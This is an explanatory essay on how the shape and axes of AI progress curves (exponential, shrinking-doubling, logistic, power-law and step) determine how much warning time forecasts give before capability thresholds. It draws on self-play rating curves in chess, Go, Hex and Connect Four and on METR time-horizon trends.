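# What the shape of AI progress curves implies about warning time

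## What do AI progress curves measure, and what is warning time?

A progress curve plots a measure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's performance, such as a game rating, a prediction error or a test score, against training steps, computing power or calendar time. People use these curves to judge how fast AI is improving and to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a particular task, such as finding flaws in software without help. These estimates matter to governments and AI companies because safeguards take time to build. How much warning time a curve can give depends as much on what its axes represent as on its shape.

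Computer chess has two very different progress curves for the same ability. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above every human. That period starts in 1957 with a program rated around 800 and ends in 2006 with Rybka, whose rating of 2902 exceeded the highest that any human had reached. The early rating is unreliable because it comes from a graph with no stated source. For Go, AI Impacts (2020) estimates that the same progress took over 30 years.

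*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero was given only the rules, started with random moves, and learned by playing against itself. After four hours it outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program that was already far better than human players. It outperformed the champion program Elmo at shogi (Japanese chess) in under two hours, and an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaGo Lee, at Go in eight hours.

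Superhuman chess programs had existed for eleven years by then, so the four hours were not the world's warning time for superhuman chess. The run also relied on 5,000 specialised chips and decades of research. But an observer whose only evidence came from inside that run would have had at most four hours' warning.

### Three horizontal axes

AlphaZero's curve has training steps on its horizontal axis. A step is one adjustment of the network's internal numbers, made for AlphaZero after a batch of 4,096 examples. The time per step varies by game: 300,000 steps took four hours in chess, while 165,000 took eight hours in Go. Usually only the developer can see the curve during a training run.

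A chart with computing power on the horizontal axis compares many fully or partly trained models. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained small AlphaZero agents of many sizes on two board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and rated pools of 1,326 and 714 agents. They then traced the frontier, which is the best rating any agent reached with a given amount of computing power or less. Each agent's training curve touches the frontier and then falls below it, because although the agent keeps improving, a larger network would have reached a higher rating with the same computing power. Such a frontier shows the performance that a given amount of computing power can produce, but not when someone will decide to use that much.

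Release date is the axis that matters most for policy, and the hardest to interpret. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on a single ability scale, without telling their statistical model anything about dates or computing power. Plotted against release date, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, the same scores also lay roughly on a straight line. The two plots fit together through a simple relation:

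C = k·ln F + b

Here C is a model's ability, F the computing power used to train it, and b the quality of its algorithms. If F grows by a constant factor each year, ln F grows by a constant amount, and so does C. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add around 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A trend over time therefore depends on spending, hardware and algorithms, and its pace can change when growth in any of them does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more cautious about how inputs translate into abilities, allowing that exponential growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) may produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

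### The shapes of curves

Four families of curve recur in the debate about AI progress. Their shapes depend on whether each axis is linear, where equal distances represent equal amounts, or logarithmic, where equal distances represent equal multiples. "Semi-logarithmic" below means that only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

| Form | Formula | Linear axes | Semi-logarithmic | Log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
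| Exponential | y = y0·e^(kt) | steepens | straight line | bends upward |
| Superexponential (hyperbolic case) | y = y0/(1 − t/T) | steepens towards a vertical line at T | bends upward | bends upward |
| Power law (b above 0) | y = a·x^b | steepens if b is above 1, flattens if below | flattens | straight line |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0))) | S-shape | straight at first, then flattens | bends upward, then flattens |

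An exponential has a fixed doubling time, ln 2/k. In a power law, doubling the input always multiplies y by 2^b. If b is negative, the power law describes a quantity that falls, such as prediction error. Changing the horizontal axis can turn one form into the other. Suppose performance is a power law in computing power, y = a·x^b, and computing power itself grows exponentially, x = x0·e^(gt). Then y = a·x0^b·e^(bgt), which is an exponential in time. So two researchers can correctly describe the same trend as a power law in computing power and an exponential in time.

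Growth is superexponential when its doubling time shrinks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies how this might arise if AI systems speed up the research that improves AI. A common model sets the rate of improvement at dy/dt = k·y^r. Growth is exponential when r = 1 and quadratic, a power law in time, when r = ½. Any r above 1 produces a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date T. Ord shows that superexponential growth can also occur without such a vertical asymptote. The equation dy/dt = y·ln y yields y0^(e^t), a double exponential whose doubling time shrinks forever but whose value is finite at every date. A curve has a vertical asymptote if the times needed for each further small gain add up to a finite total, even as the gains continue without limit. Ord does not expect any real process to reach an asymptote, because some limit will slow it first.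 A hyperbola could still describe a long stretch of progress better than an exponential does.

The logistic curve has such a limit, the ceiling L. It steepens until it reaches half the ceiling at its inflection point, t0, and then flattens. Its early part is close to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t0)). At any height y, the logistic is below the exponential by the fraction y/L, so the gap is 1% when the curve has reached 1% of its ceiling and 10% when it has reached 10%. Ordinary measurement noise can easily hide gaps of that size, so someone looking at early data cannot tell from the fit alone whether a ceiling lies ahead.

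### From an ability gap to a success rate

Logistic curves also convert a difference in ability into a chance of success. This use doesn't involve time.

The ratings in chess come from the Elo system. A single rating means little in isolation, but the gap between two ratings gives the expected score of one player against the other, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For player i, with rating r_i, against player j, with rating r_j:

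E = 1/(1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, a lead of 200 about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Further points raise the score less and less, because it cannot exceed 1.

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, as Neumann and Gros explain. In this model, every player has a positive strength γ, and the expected score is the player's share of the two strengths, γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, r = 400·log10 γ, so the vertical axis of a rating chart is already logarithmic, even though its numbers are evenly spaced. A rating that rises linearly over time means strength is growing exponentially, and a rating that rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power means strength follows a power law. On the frontier in both Connect Four and Pentago, strength grew as computing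 power to the power 0.55. An agent with twice the training compute of its opponent could expect a score of about 0.59.

Even when a player's rating climbs at a constant pace, their expected score against an opponent whose rating stays the same follows an S-curve over time. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average between 1957 and 2006, according to AI Impacts' figures. At that pace, a program's expected score against a fixed opponent takes about 18 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

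Item response theory, a statistical method that grew up in educational testing, applies the same idea with tasks in place of opponents. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that ability and difficulty enter the exponent only through their difference, just as two Elo ratings do. The formulas are identical except for the unit, with one unit here equal to about 174 Elo points. The method doesn't require knowing the difficulties beforehand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes how it estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of successes and failures. A program can guess the abilities, find the difficulties that fit them best, revise the abilities to fit those difficulties,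 and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The ability scale of Ho and colleagues is a variant that uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each question. They add a slope α for each benchmark and predict the score as the logistic function of α·(C − D), where C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% where its ability equals the difficulty, and a higher slope makes scores rise more abruptly around that point. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, scores take about eight years to rise from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and about 19 months on one with a slope of 5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) instead uses the time humans need for a task as a proxy for its difficulty, and derives a "time horizon" for each model. These methods do not establish whether any of the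 scales measures capability itself.

### Warning time

Warning time is the time between when the available evidence would justify acting and when AI crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for a response. Deciding when evidence justifies acting takes judgement, because different actions need different amounts of evidence. A faint trend may be enough to justify commissioning a new test but far too little to justify halting a training run. The same curve can therefore give years of warning for a minor precaution and none for a drastic one. Warning time also depends on who has the evidence, since people outside a company get no warning from training logs that only the company can see.

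Trend notice comes from measuring a quantity well before it reaches the threshold and extrapolating. Ho and colleagues do this when they project their ability frontier three years ahead, to October 2028. They also tested the method on past data and found that a trend line ending at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. They chose that date as a hard test because it came just before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The result is respectable for a broad average over one year, but it is weaker evidence about any single ability or longer periods.

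First-sign notice begins later, when a system first shows the ability in weak form. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this kind of trigger for security measures, which it says should be based mainly on demonstrated capabilities, and notes that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks already work this way. For labour-market policy, it proposes waiting for visible economic effects. It acknowledges that this assumes disruption will unfold over years, so the choice of trigger presupposes a slow curve.

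Tests for dangerous abilities give early warning only if they look for something milder than the danger itself. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing as a way to find a lower bound on how dangerous a system is, set by the most severe test it has passed. If the tests have the same sensitivity r at every level, the chance that they have shown that the system crossed a given threshold is 1 − e^(−r·d), where d is how far past the threshold it has gone. At the moment of crossing, d is zero, and so is the chance of detection. Evaluators can therefore detect the crossing only after it happens, which makes the warning time negative unless they set their alarm at a lower level.

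Warning signs can also come from inside a network. In experiments with small networks similar to language models, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used an internal precursor of a known ability to predict when the ability would appear, about 15% of the training run in advance. The loss curves (average prediction error during training) helped to rank the runs but gave no lead time. The method has not yet been shown to work on the largest models, and the warning lasts only a fraction of one training run, which would be minutes or hours in a run like AlphaZero's.

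A smooth curve can still leave people with little warning, partly because they may not know where on it the threshold lies. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that even if prediction error follows a perfectly straight line, nobody knew beforehand which level of error would correspond to which level of chess skill, and nobody knows which level corresponds to the ability to kill everyone. This objection is strong where the plotted quantity is only loosely related to the feared ability, but weaker where the threshold is itself a point on the scale, such as the rating of the best human player.

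An average can also rise steadily while one of its parts jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of language models improving sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

It also takes time to notice that the pace of progress has changed. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, and their method typically needed two to three months of new data to detect it. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without acceleration, so a careful reader would want to wait longer or look for other evidence.

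One weakness of first-sign notice is that people argue about the signs. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that in 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky argues that if the people closest to a breakthrough can be that wrong, outsiders should not count on a moment when everyone agrees that it is near. He chose his few anecdotes to support this argument, so they cannot show how often such mistakes happen. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a starker example of waiting too long, in which hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel the rest. A chart of the greatest distance anyone had been from the Earth would have stayed almost flat for nearly all of that time,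 so a chart of rocket engines would have been more useful.

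## How much notice would each curve shape give?

Setting a curve's formula equal to a threshold and solving for time gives the time between a measurement and the crossing. This counts as warning time only if the measurement is good enough evidence to justify acting. The starting level is today's frontier for trend notice, and the level at which the first weak signs appear for first-sign notice. The calculation requires the curve's form and parameters, which nobody knows exactly, and early data are rarely enough to determine the form. Still, comparing the results for different forms shows how much of a forecast comes from the choice of form alone.

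### Constant doubling times

If a quantity starts at H0 and doubles every D months, its level after t months is H0·2^(t/D). Call the threshold H1. Setting the level equal to H1 and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

notice = D·log2(H1/H0)

The logarithm is simply the number of doublings left.

This example uses an invented model with a time horizon of 16 hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a human 16 hours. The threshold is 167 hours, or one month of full-time work under the 2,000-hour work-year in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). That forecast is part of the research behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially when time horizons reach about a month.

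The threshold is 10.4 times the current level, or 3.4 doublings away. That gives about 12 months of notice if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 24 if each takes seven. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, the nonprofit that developed the time horizon measure, reports a doubling time of roughly seven months from 2019 to 2025.

At a given doubling pace, the time to reach a threshold depends only on its ratio to the current level, so very distant thresholds are closer in time than they look. A threshold of 250,000 hours, or 125 work-years, is about 1,500 times as high as the one-month threshold of 167 hours. It is 13.9 doublings away, which takes 50 months at the faster pace, only about four times as long as reaching the one-month threshold.

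The formula works for anything that doubles steadily. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, applies it to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates the uplift minus 1. One of the group's forecasters puts current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. The threshold is an uplift of 20, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But the same forecaster treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on current uplift, and growth from 0.04 to 19 takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months. Starting from the lower estimate adds almost two years to the forecast, with the same doubling time and threshold.

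A constant doubling time also requires each doubling to be equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolated from the doubling time in the easier range would have expected the later doublings too soon.

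### Doublings that get shorter

Now let each doubling take 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this form of growth a probability of 40–45%, partly because going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may take less progress than going from one hour to two. In the example, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the next 3.24, and the one after that 2.92. If α is the shrinkage (here 0.1) and n is the number of doublings to the threshold, the total is a geometric series:

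notice = D·(1 − (1 − α)^n)/α

If doublings get shorter over time, the time to reach the 167-hour threshold falls only from about 12 months to 11, because the doublings have not shortened much by then. The time to reach the 250,000-hour threshold falls from about 50 months to 28.

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches D/α, which is 36 months in the example. The curve crosses every threshold before then, however high. It would reach a horizon of a trillion hours after about 35 months. Written as a function of time, the curve is

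H = H0/(1 − t/36)^6.58

This is the hyperbolic growth that Ord describes, with the exponent r at only about 1.15.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist who blogs as titotal, derives the general version of this curve. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date, D/α, which doesn't depend on the current level or the threshold, so a model could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and still reach infinity on the same day. A Reddit user made a similar change to the AI 2027 code, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The forecast still peaked in mid-2026, though its median was 2035. As titotal acknowledges, a curve that reaches infinity can be a fair approximation over a short period. But choosing that shape requires evidence, and a recent speed-up is weak evidence because many other accelerating curves would also fit it.

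The AI Futures Project accepted some of this criticism. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting the errors found by titotal and another critic moved one median from August 2027 to November 2029. But the group still expects the time horizon to become infinite eventually, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that AI systems will at some point outperform humans on tasks of every length. The horizon is infinite if AI systems succeed at least 50% of the time on tasks of any length, which doesn't require infinite ability. Reaching infinity at a finite date is therefore more reasonable for time horizons than for most quantities. But this argument doesn't establish when that date is, or support a shrinkage of 10% over one of 5%.

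That choice matters a lot for distant thresholds. The table keeps the starting level at 16 hours and the first doubling at 3.6 months, and changes only how long each later doubling takes.

| Each doubling takes | Notice of 167 hours | Notice of 250,000 hours | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | 14 months | 100 months | never |
| the same time | 12 months | 50 months | never |
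| 5% less time | 11 months | 37 months | after 72 months |
| 10% less time | 11 months | 28 months | after 36 months |
| 20% less time | 10 months | 17 months | after 18 months |

Across the table, the amount of notice varies by about four months for a one-month horizon and by about seven years for a 125-year horizon. Full forecasting models can be just as sensitive to curve shape. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only how much harder or easier each doubling gets could move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The paper's own model leaves out time horizons for this reason.

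Some accelerating curves never reach infinity, and they give intermediate amounts of notice. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, fits eight types of curve to several measures of progress, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. If that logarithm rises linearly, notice is proportional to the number of doublings left. If it follows an accelerating quadratic, notice of distant thresholds grows roughly with the square root of that number, so four times as many doublings take about twice as long. If it rises exponentially, notice grows only with the logarithm of the number of doublings. If it follows a hyperbola, it reaches infinity at a finite date.

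Forecasts from real data diverge in the same way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several of these forms to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2. The mean date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with a constant doubling time and November 2027 with a quadratic, a difference of ten months. For a 125-year horizon, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, over two and a half years apart. A curve with a ceiling fits about equally well and almost never reaches either threshold.

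### Scores with a ceiling

The logistic curve gives different amounts of notice at different heights. Let p be the score as a share of the ceiling, y/L. Solving the logistic formula for time gives t = t0 + (1/k)·ln(p/(1 − p)), where k is the growth rate and t0 the inflection point. The time from one share, p1, to a higher one, p2, is therefore

notice = (1/k)·[ln(p2/(1 − p2)) − ln(p1/(1 − p1))]

On a logistic curve, the notice between two scores is the difference in their log-odds divided by the growth rate k, so it doesn't depend on when the inflection point occurs. The notice is 2.94/k from 5% to 50% and 4.39/k from 10% to 90%. If the score doubles every 3.6 months while it is still low, k is about 0.19 per month, and the two climbs take about 15 and 23 months.

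Someone who mistook the early part of this curve for an exponential would expect the climb from 5% to 50% to take 12 months instead of 15. They would expect the climb from 10% to 90% to take 11 months instead of 23, about half the true time. People who overlook a ceiling therefore act too soon. It is more dangerous to assume a ceiling that does not exist, because progress then crosses the threshold earlier than they planned.

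METR's simpler model gives a rough idea of realistic values for k. It treats the share of AI research that AI can automate as a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute. It starts with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes roughly a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute (e^1.5 to e^4.2). If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, going from 10% to 90% automation would take between two and a half and seven years. In METR's full model, growth varies because automation speeds up research and the supply of computing power later grows more slowly.

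The position of the ceiling matters most when the threshold is close to it. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, to estimate when scores would reach 1.5. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. If the threshold had been 1.9, lowering the ceiling by 0.25 would have meant that scores never reached the threshold.

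### Power laws in computing power

A power law in computing power contains no dates, so finding the notice requires a second assumption about how fast computing power grows. The standard example is training loss, which falls towards a floor that more computing power cannot remove. The part above the floor is the reducible loss. If it is proportional to F^(−b), where F is computing power, then reducing it from R0 to R1 takes (R0/R1)^(1/b) times as much computing power. If computing power grows by a factor g each year,

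notice in years = ln(R0/R1)/(b·ln g)

With an exponent b of 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that takes about 8.6 years. Measured exponents vary, and an exponent of 0.04 would give 10.8 years, while 0.06 would give 7.2. The strength of Neumann and Gros's board-game agents has a much larger exponent, 0.55, so it would double in about nine months at the same growth rate.

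The growth rate of computing power can matter even more over long periods, because it depends on money, chips and electricity. METR assumes 2.6-fold growth a year until 2029, and at that rate halving the reducible loss would take 14.5 years. It assumes growth of only 1.25-fold a year by 2058, and at that rate the same halving would take 62 years. If better software counts as extra computing power, METR's early assumptions imply 13-fold growth a year and a halving in about 5.4 years.

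These long times apply to the loss, so they give long notice of an ability only if that ability requires a large fall in the loss.

### Sudden steps

A step has no slope to extrapolate. If an ability goes from absent to above the threshold between two measurements, the first sign and the crossing are the same event, so first-sign notice is zero. Testing more often lets people find out about the crossing sooner, but only another kind of evidence, such as a precursor inside the network, could warn them before it happens.

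A milder case is a jump in a curve that otherwise keeps growing. If the level suddenly rises by a factor J, the notice falls by D·log2 J. In the example, an eightfold jump removes three doublings and leaves about six weeks of the original 12 months. Growth can also speed up after a jump. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast on three of its four measures. If the doubling time also halved in the example, the six weeks would shrink to three.

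New models arrive one at a time, so every frontier advances in steps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That is 1.26 doublings, compared with the 0.7 expected from a doubling time of 3.6 months. If these estimates are accurate, this one release would bring every later threshold crossing forward by about two months.

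People can also experience a step even when the underlying curve is smooth. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *November Inflection* (2026), describes the coding models of November 2025 as slightly better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line".

### Errors in the threshold

If the estimate of a threshold's height is wrong, the estimate of when it will be reached is wrong too, by an amount that depends on the slope of the curve. For exponential growth with doubling time D, a threshold m times as high as expected is reached D·log2 m later. In the example, an error by a factor of two shifts the date by 3.6 months and an error by a factor of ten shifts it by 12 months, however far away the threshold is.

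Even so, uncertainty about thresholds can be large enough to dominate a forecast. Lifland's 80% range for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs runs from one month to 1,200 years, a difference of 13.8 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches the two ends of that range 50 months apart. If it doubles every seven months, the gap is eight years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap shrinks to 19 months. Accelerating growth makes the exact threshold less important, but it does so by bringing all the possible dates closer to the present.

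Errors in the current level have the same effect in the opposite direction. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. With a threshold of 167 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lower value gives 18 months' notice and the upper value five. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, traced part of this uncertainty to estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those estimates could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, which amounts to 4.3 months in the example, however distant the threshold. The error cancels if the threshold comes from the same estimates, because notice depends only on the ratio of the threshold to the current level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That would change the notice of the 167-hour threshold by at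 most about a month, but the notice of the 250,000-hour threshold by up to five, because the effect grows with the distance to the threshold.

The definition of success can also shift the level. METR publishes horizons for 80% success as well as 50%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares two ways of calculating the 80% figure, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and one for a task picked at random. Random tasks give much shorter horizons, because the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. This delays the one-month and 125-year crossings by 20 months each with constant doublings, and by 11 and 10 months respectively with the quadratic. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had produced longer 80% horizons than METR's own, so the size and direction of any correction are still in dispute.

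The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If similar ratios held at 50%, the invented model's 16 hours would shrink to less than half an hour of real work. Reaching 167 hours would then take 18 or 19 months longer at the faster pace, or about three years longer at the slower one. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would make the delay longer.

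On a logistic curve, how far an error in the threshold shifts the date depends on the threshold's height. With k at 0.19 per month, moving the threshold from 50% to 55% of the ceiling adds about one month. Moving it from 90% to 95% adds almost four, and from 95% to 99% almost nine. Errors shift the date most on the loss curve. With an exponent of 0.05 and computing power growing fivefold a year, a threshold 10% lower in reducible loss comes about 16 months later. A forecaster who knows the loss curve perfectly, but can place an ability on it only to within 10%, is therefore uncertain about the date by more than a year in either direction.

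In the table below, n is the number of doublings to the threshold, as before.

| Form | Notice | Most sensitive to | Effect of a threshold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | D·log2(H1/H0) | Doubling time D | A threshold twice as high comes D later |
| Shrinking doublings | D·(1 − (1 − α)^n)/α, always below D/α | Shrinkage α, if the threshold is distant | A threshold twice as high comes D·(1 − α)^n later |
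| Logistic | (1/k)·[ln(p2/(1 − p2)) − ln(p1/(1 − p1))] | Rate k, or ceiling L if the threshold is near it | Small at mid-height, unlimited near the ceiling |
| Power law in computing power | ln(R0/R1)/(b·ln g) | Exponent b | Half the reducible loss comes ln 2/(b·ln g) later |
| Sudden step | Zero from first signs | Date of the step | None, if the step passes both levels |

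## What shape are the rating curves of self-play systems?

A self-play system learns a game by playing against itself. Its rating curve is one of the cleanest progress curves in AI, because researchers can repeat the training many times and, in small games, know exactly how strong a perfect player would be. Within a single training run, the rating follows an S-curve against the logarithm of computing power. Across many runs, the best rating at each level of computing power is closer to a straight line. Each tenfold increase adds about the same number of Elo points until play is nearly perfect, so playing strength is a power law in computing power.

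### The self-play loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, the program that DeepMind later generalised into AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a Go position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings, and training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play to a new position and evaluates it with the network. The search spends more simulations on promising moves, so its final counts usually pick out stronger moves than the network's first guess.
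2. The program stores each position with the search's move probabilities and the winner of the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its predicted winners closer to the real ones.
4. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches.

In symbols, the third step reduces (z − v)² − Σ π·ln p, where z is the result, v is the predicted result, π is the search's probabilities and p is the network's. A small extra term penalizes extreme settings.

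The self-play loop works because searching makes a network play better, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. The final AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The program also always has an opponent of its own strength. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says that each round improves the system by a small amount, and that the better games then make the network more accurate.

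AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version of its network. The new version replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the old one, a lead of about 35 Elo points. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

### Hours to pass earlier programs

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during its first run, which lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. They did not see the oscillations and sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. Within 24 hours, AlphaGo Zero was beating a network of the same design that had learned from human games. After 36 hours it passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced the strongest version.

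| Version | Date of match or publication | Elo rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

The ratings predict that AlphaGo Zero would score about 87% against AlphaGo Master. Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with longer thinking times, so the scale works well for gaps of this size.

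The rating rose smoothly, but the program learned some skills in a different order than people do. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as a human beginner does, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of which groups of stones survive. But it learned to read ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, although they are among the first things people learn. Someone who knew the rating curve perfectly could still have badly mispredicted when the program would learn to read ladders.

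AlphaZero's curves look similar. It passed Stockfish less than halfway through its 700,000 training steps, and Elmo after 110,000. Neumann and Gros point out that the curves of both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero end in long tails with minimal improvement.

A tail like this is poor evidence that a method has reached its limit. A run on fixed hardware uses computation at a constant rate, so if every tenfold increase in total computation adds 500 points, the program gains 500 points between the first hour and the tenth, and another 500 between the tenth and the hundredth. Its curve flattens from the start when plotted against hours, even though its rating has no ceiling. A curve may also flatten because the network is too small. Neumann and Gros extrapolate from their results on small games to estimate that networks up to 100 times larger could have reached higher ratings in the same training time.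 They warn that Go, chess and shogi are much bigger games and may follow a different trend.

### Hex

The clearest evidence on the frontier comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studies the game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones chose it because the board size is easy to vary and the game is easy to run quickly on graphics cards. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he used it to fix the top of the rating scale. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them in about 700 million games.

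Each run's rating followed a rough sigmoid against the logarithm of computing power, from random play to a plateau. On every board, the frontier was flat at random play, climbed in a straight line, and then flattened at perfect play. During the climb, the rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Each increase in board size, such as from 7×7 to 8×8, multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven.

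Jones did not know beforehand whether performance would spike, which might have meant that a model had suddenly gained a key insight. He found no spikes, but he cautions that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

Results on small boards also predicted results on large ones. Jones fitted the frontier using only boards up to a certain size, then compared its predictions with the results on larger boards. The prediction error began small and fell exponentially as he added more boards to the fit. This is the best case for trend notice, because small experiments could predict the results of larger ones before anyone ran them. All the training took about 500 hours of processor time on consumer graphics cards. However, the prediction worked within one game and one training method, and the top of the scale was known in advance.

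Jones also found that computing power used in training can replace computing power used during play. With ten times as much training, an agent needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating. The reverse also holds, so a developer can raise the rating of a finished model by letting it search for longer. Forecasters who rely on a training curve with a fixed search budget would get no warning of this gain.

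### Connect Four and Pentago

Because a rating is 400 times the logarithm of playing strength γ, a straight line in Elo is a power law in strength. If the frontier rises by c points for each tenfold increase in computing power C, then

γ ∝ C^(c/400)

Jones's 500 points therefore correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, which corresponds to only 220 points. They cannot explain the difference, but suggest that it may be due to the games or to the design of the networks, since Jones varied the networks' depth as well as their width.

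In a simple model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with C1 draws beats a player with C2 draws with probability C1/(C1 + C2), so strength equals computing power and the exponent is exactly 1. *When Agents Slow Down* uses the same slope, 400 points per tenfold increase, as a reference for AI agents that can make repeated independent attempts at a task. The Hex agents gained more strength from extra computing power than they would have from repeated guessing, and the Connect Four agents gained less.

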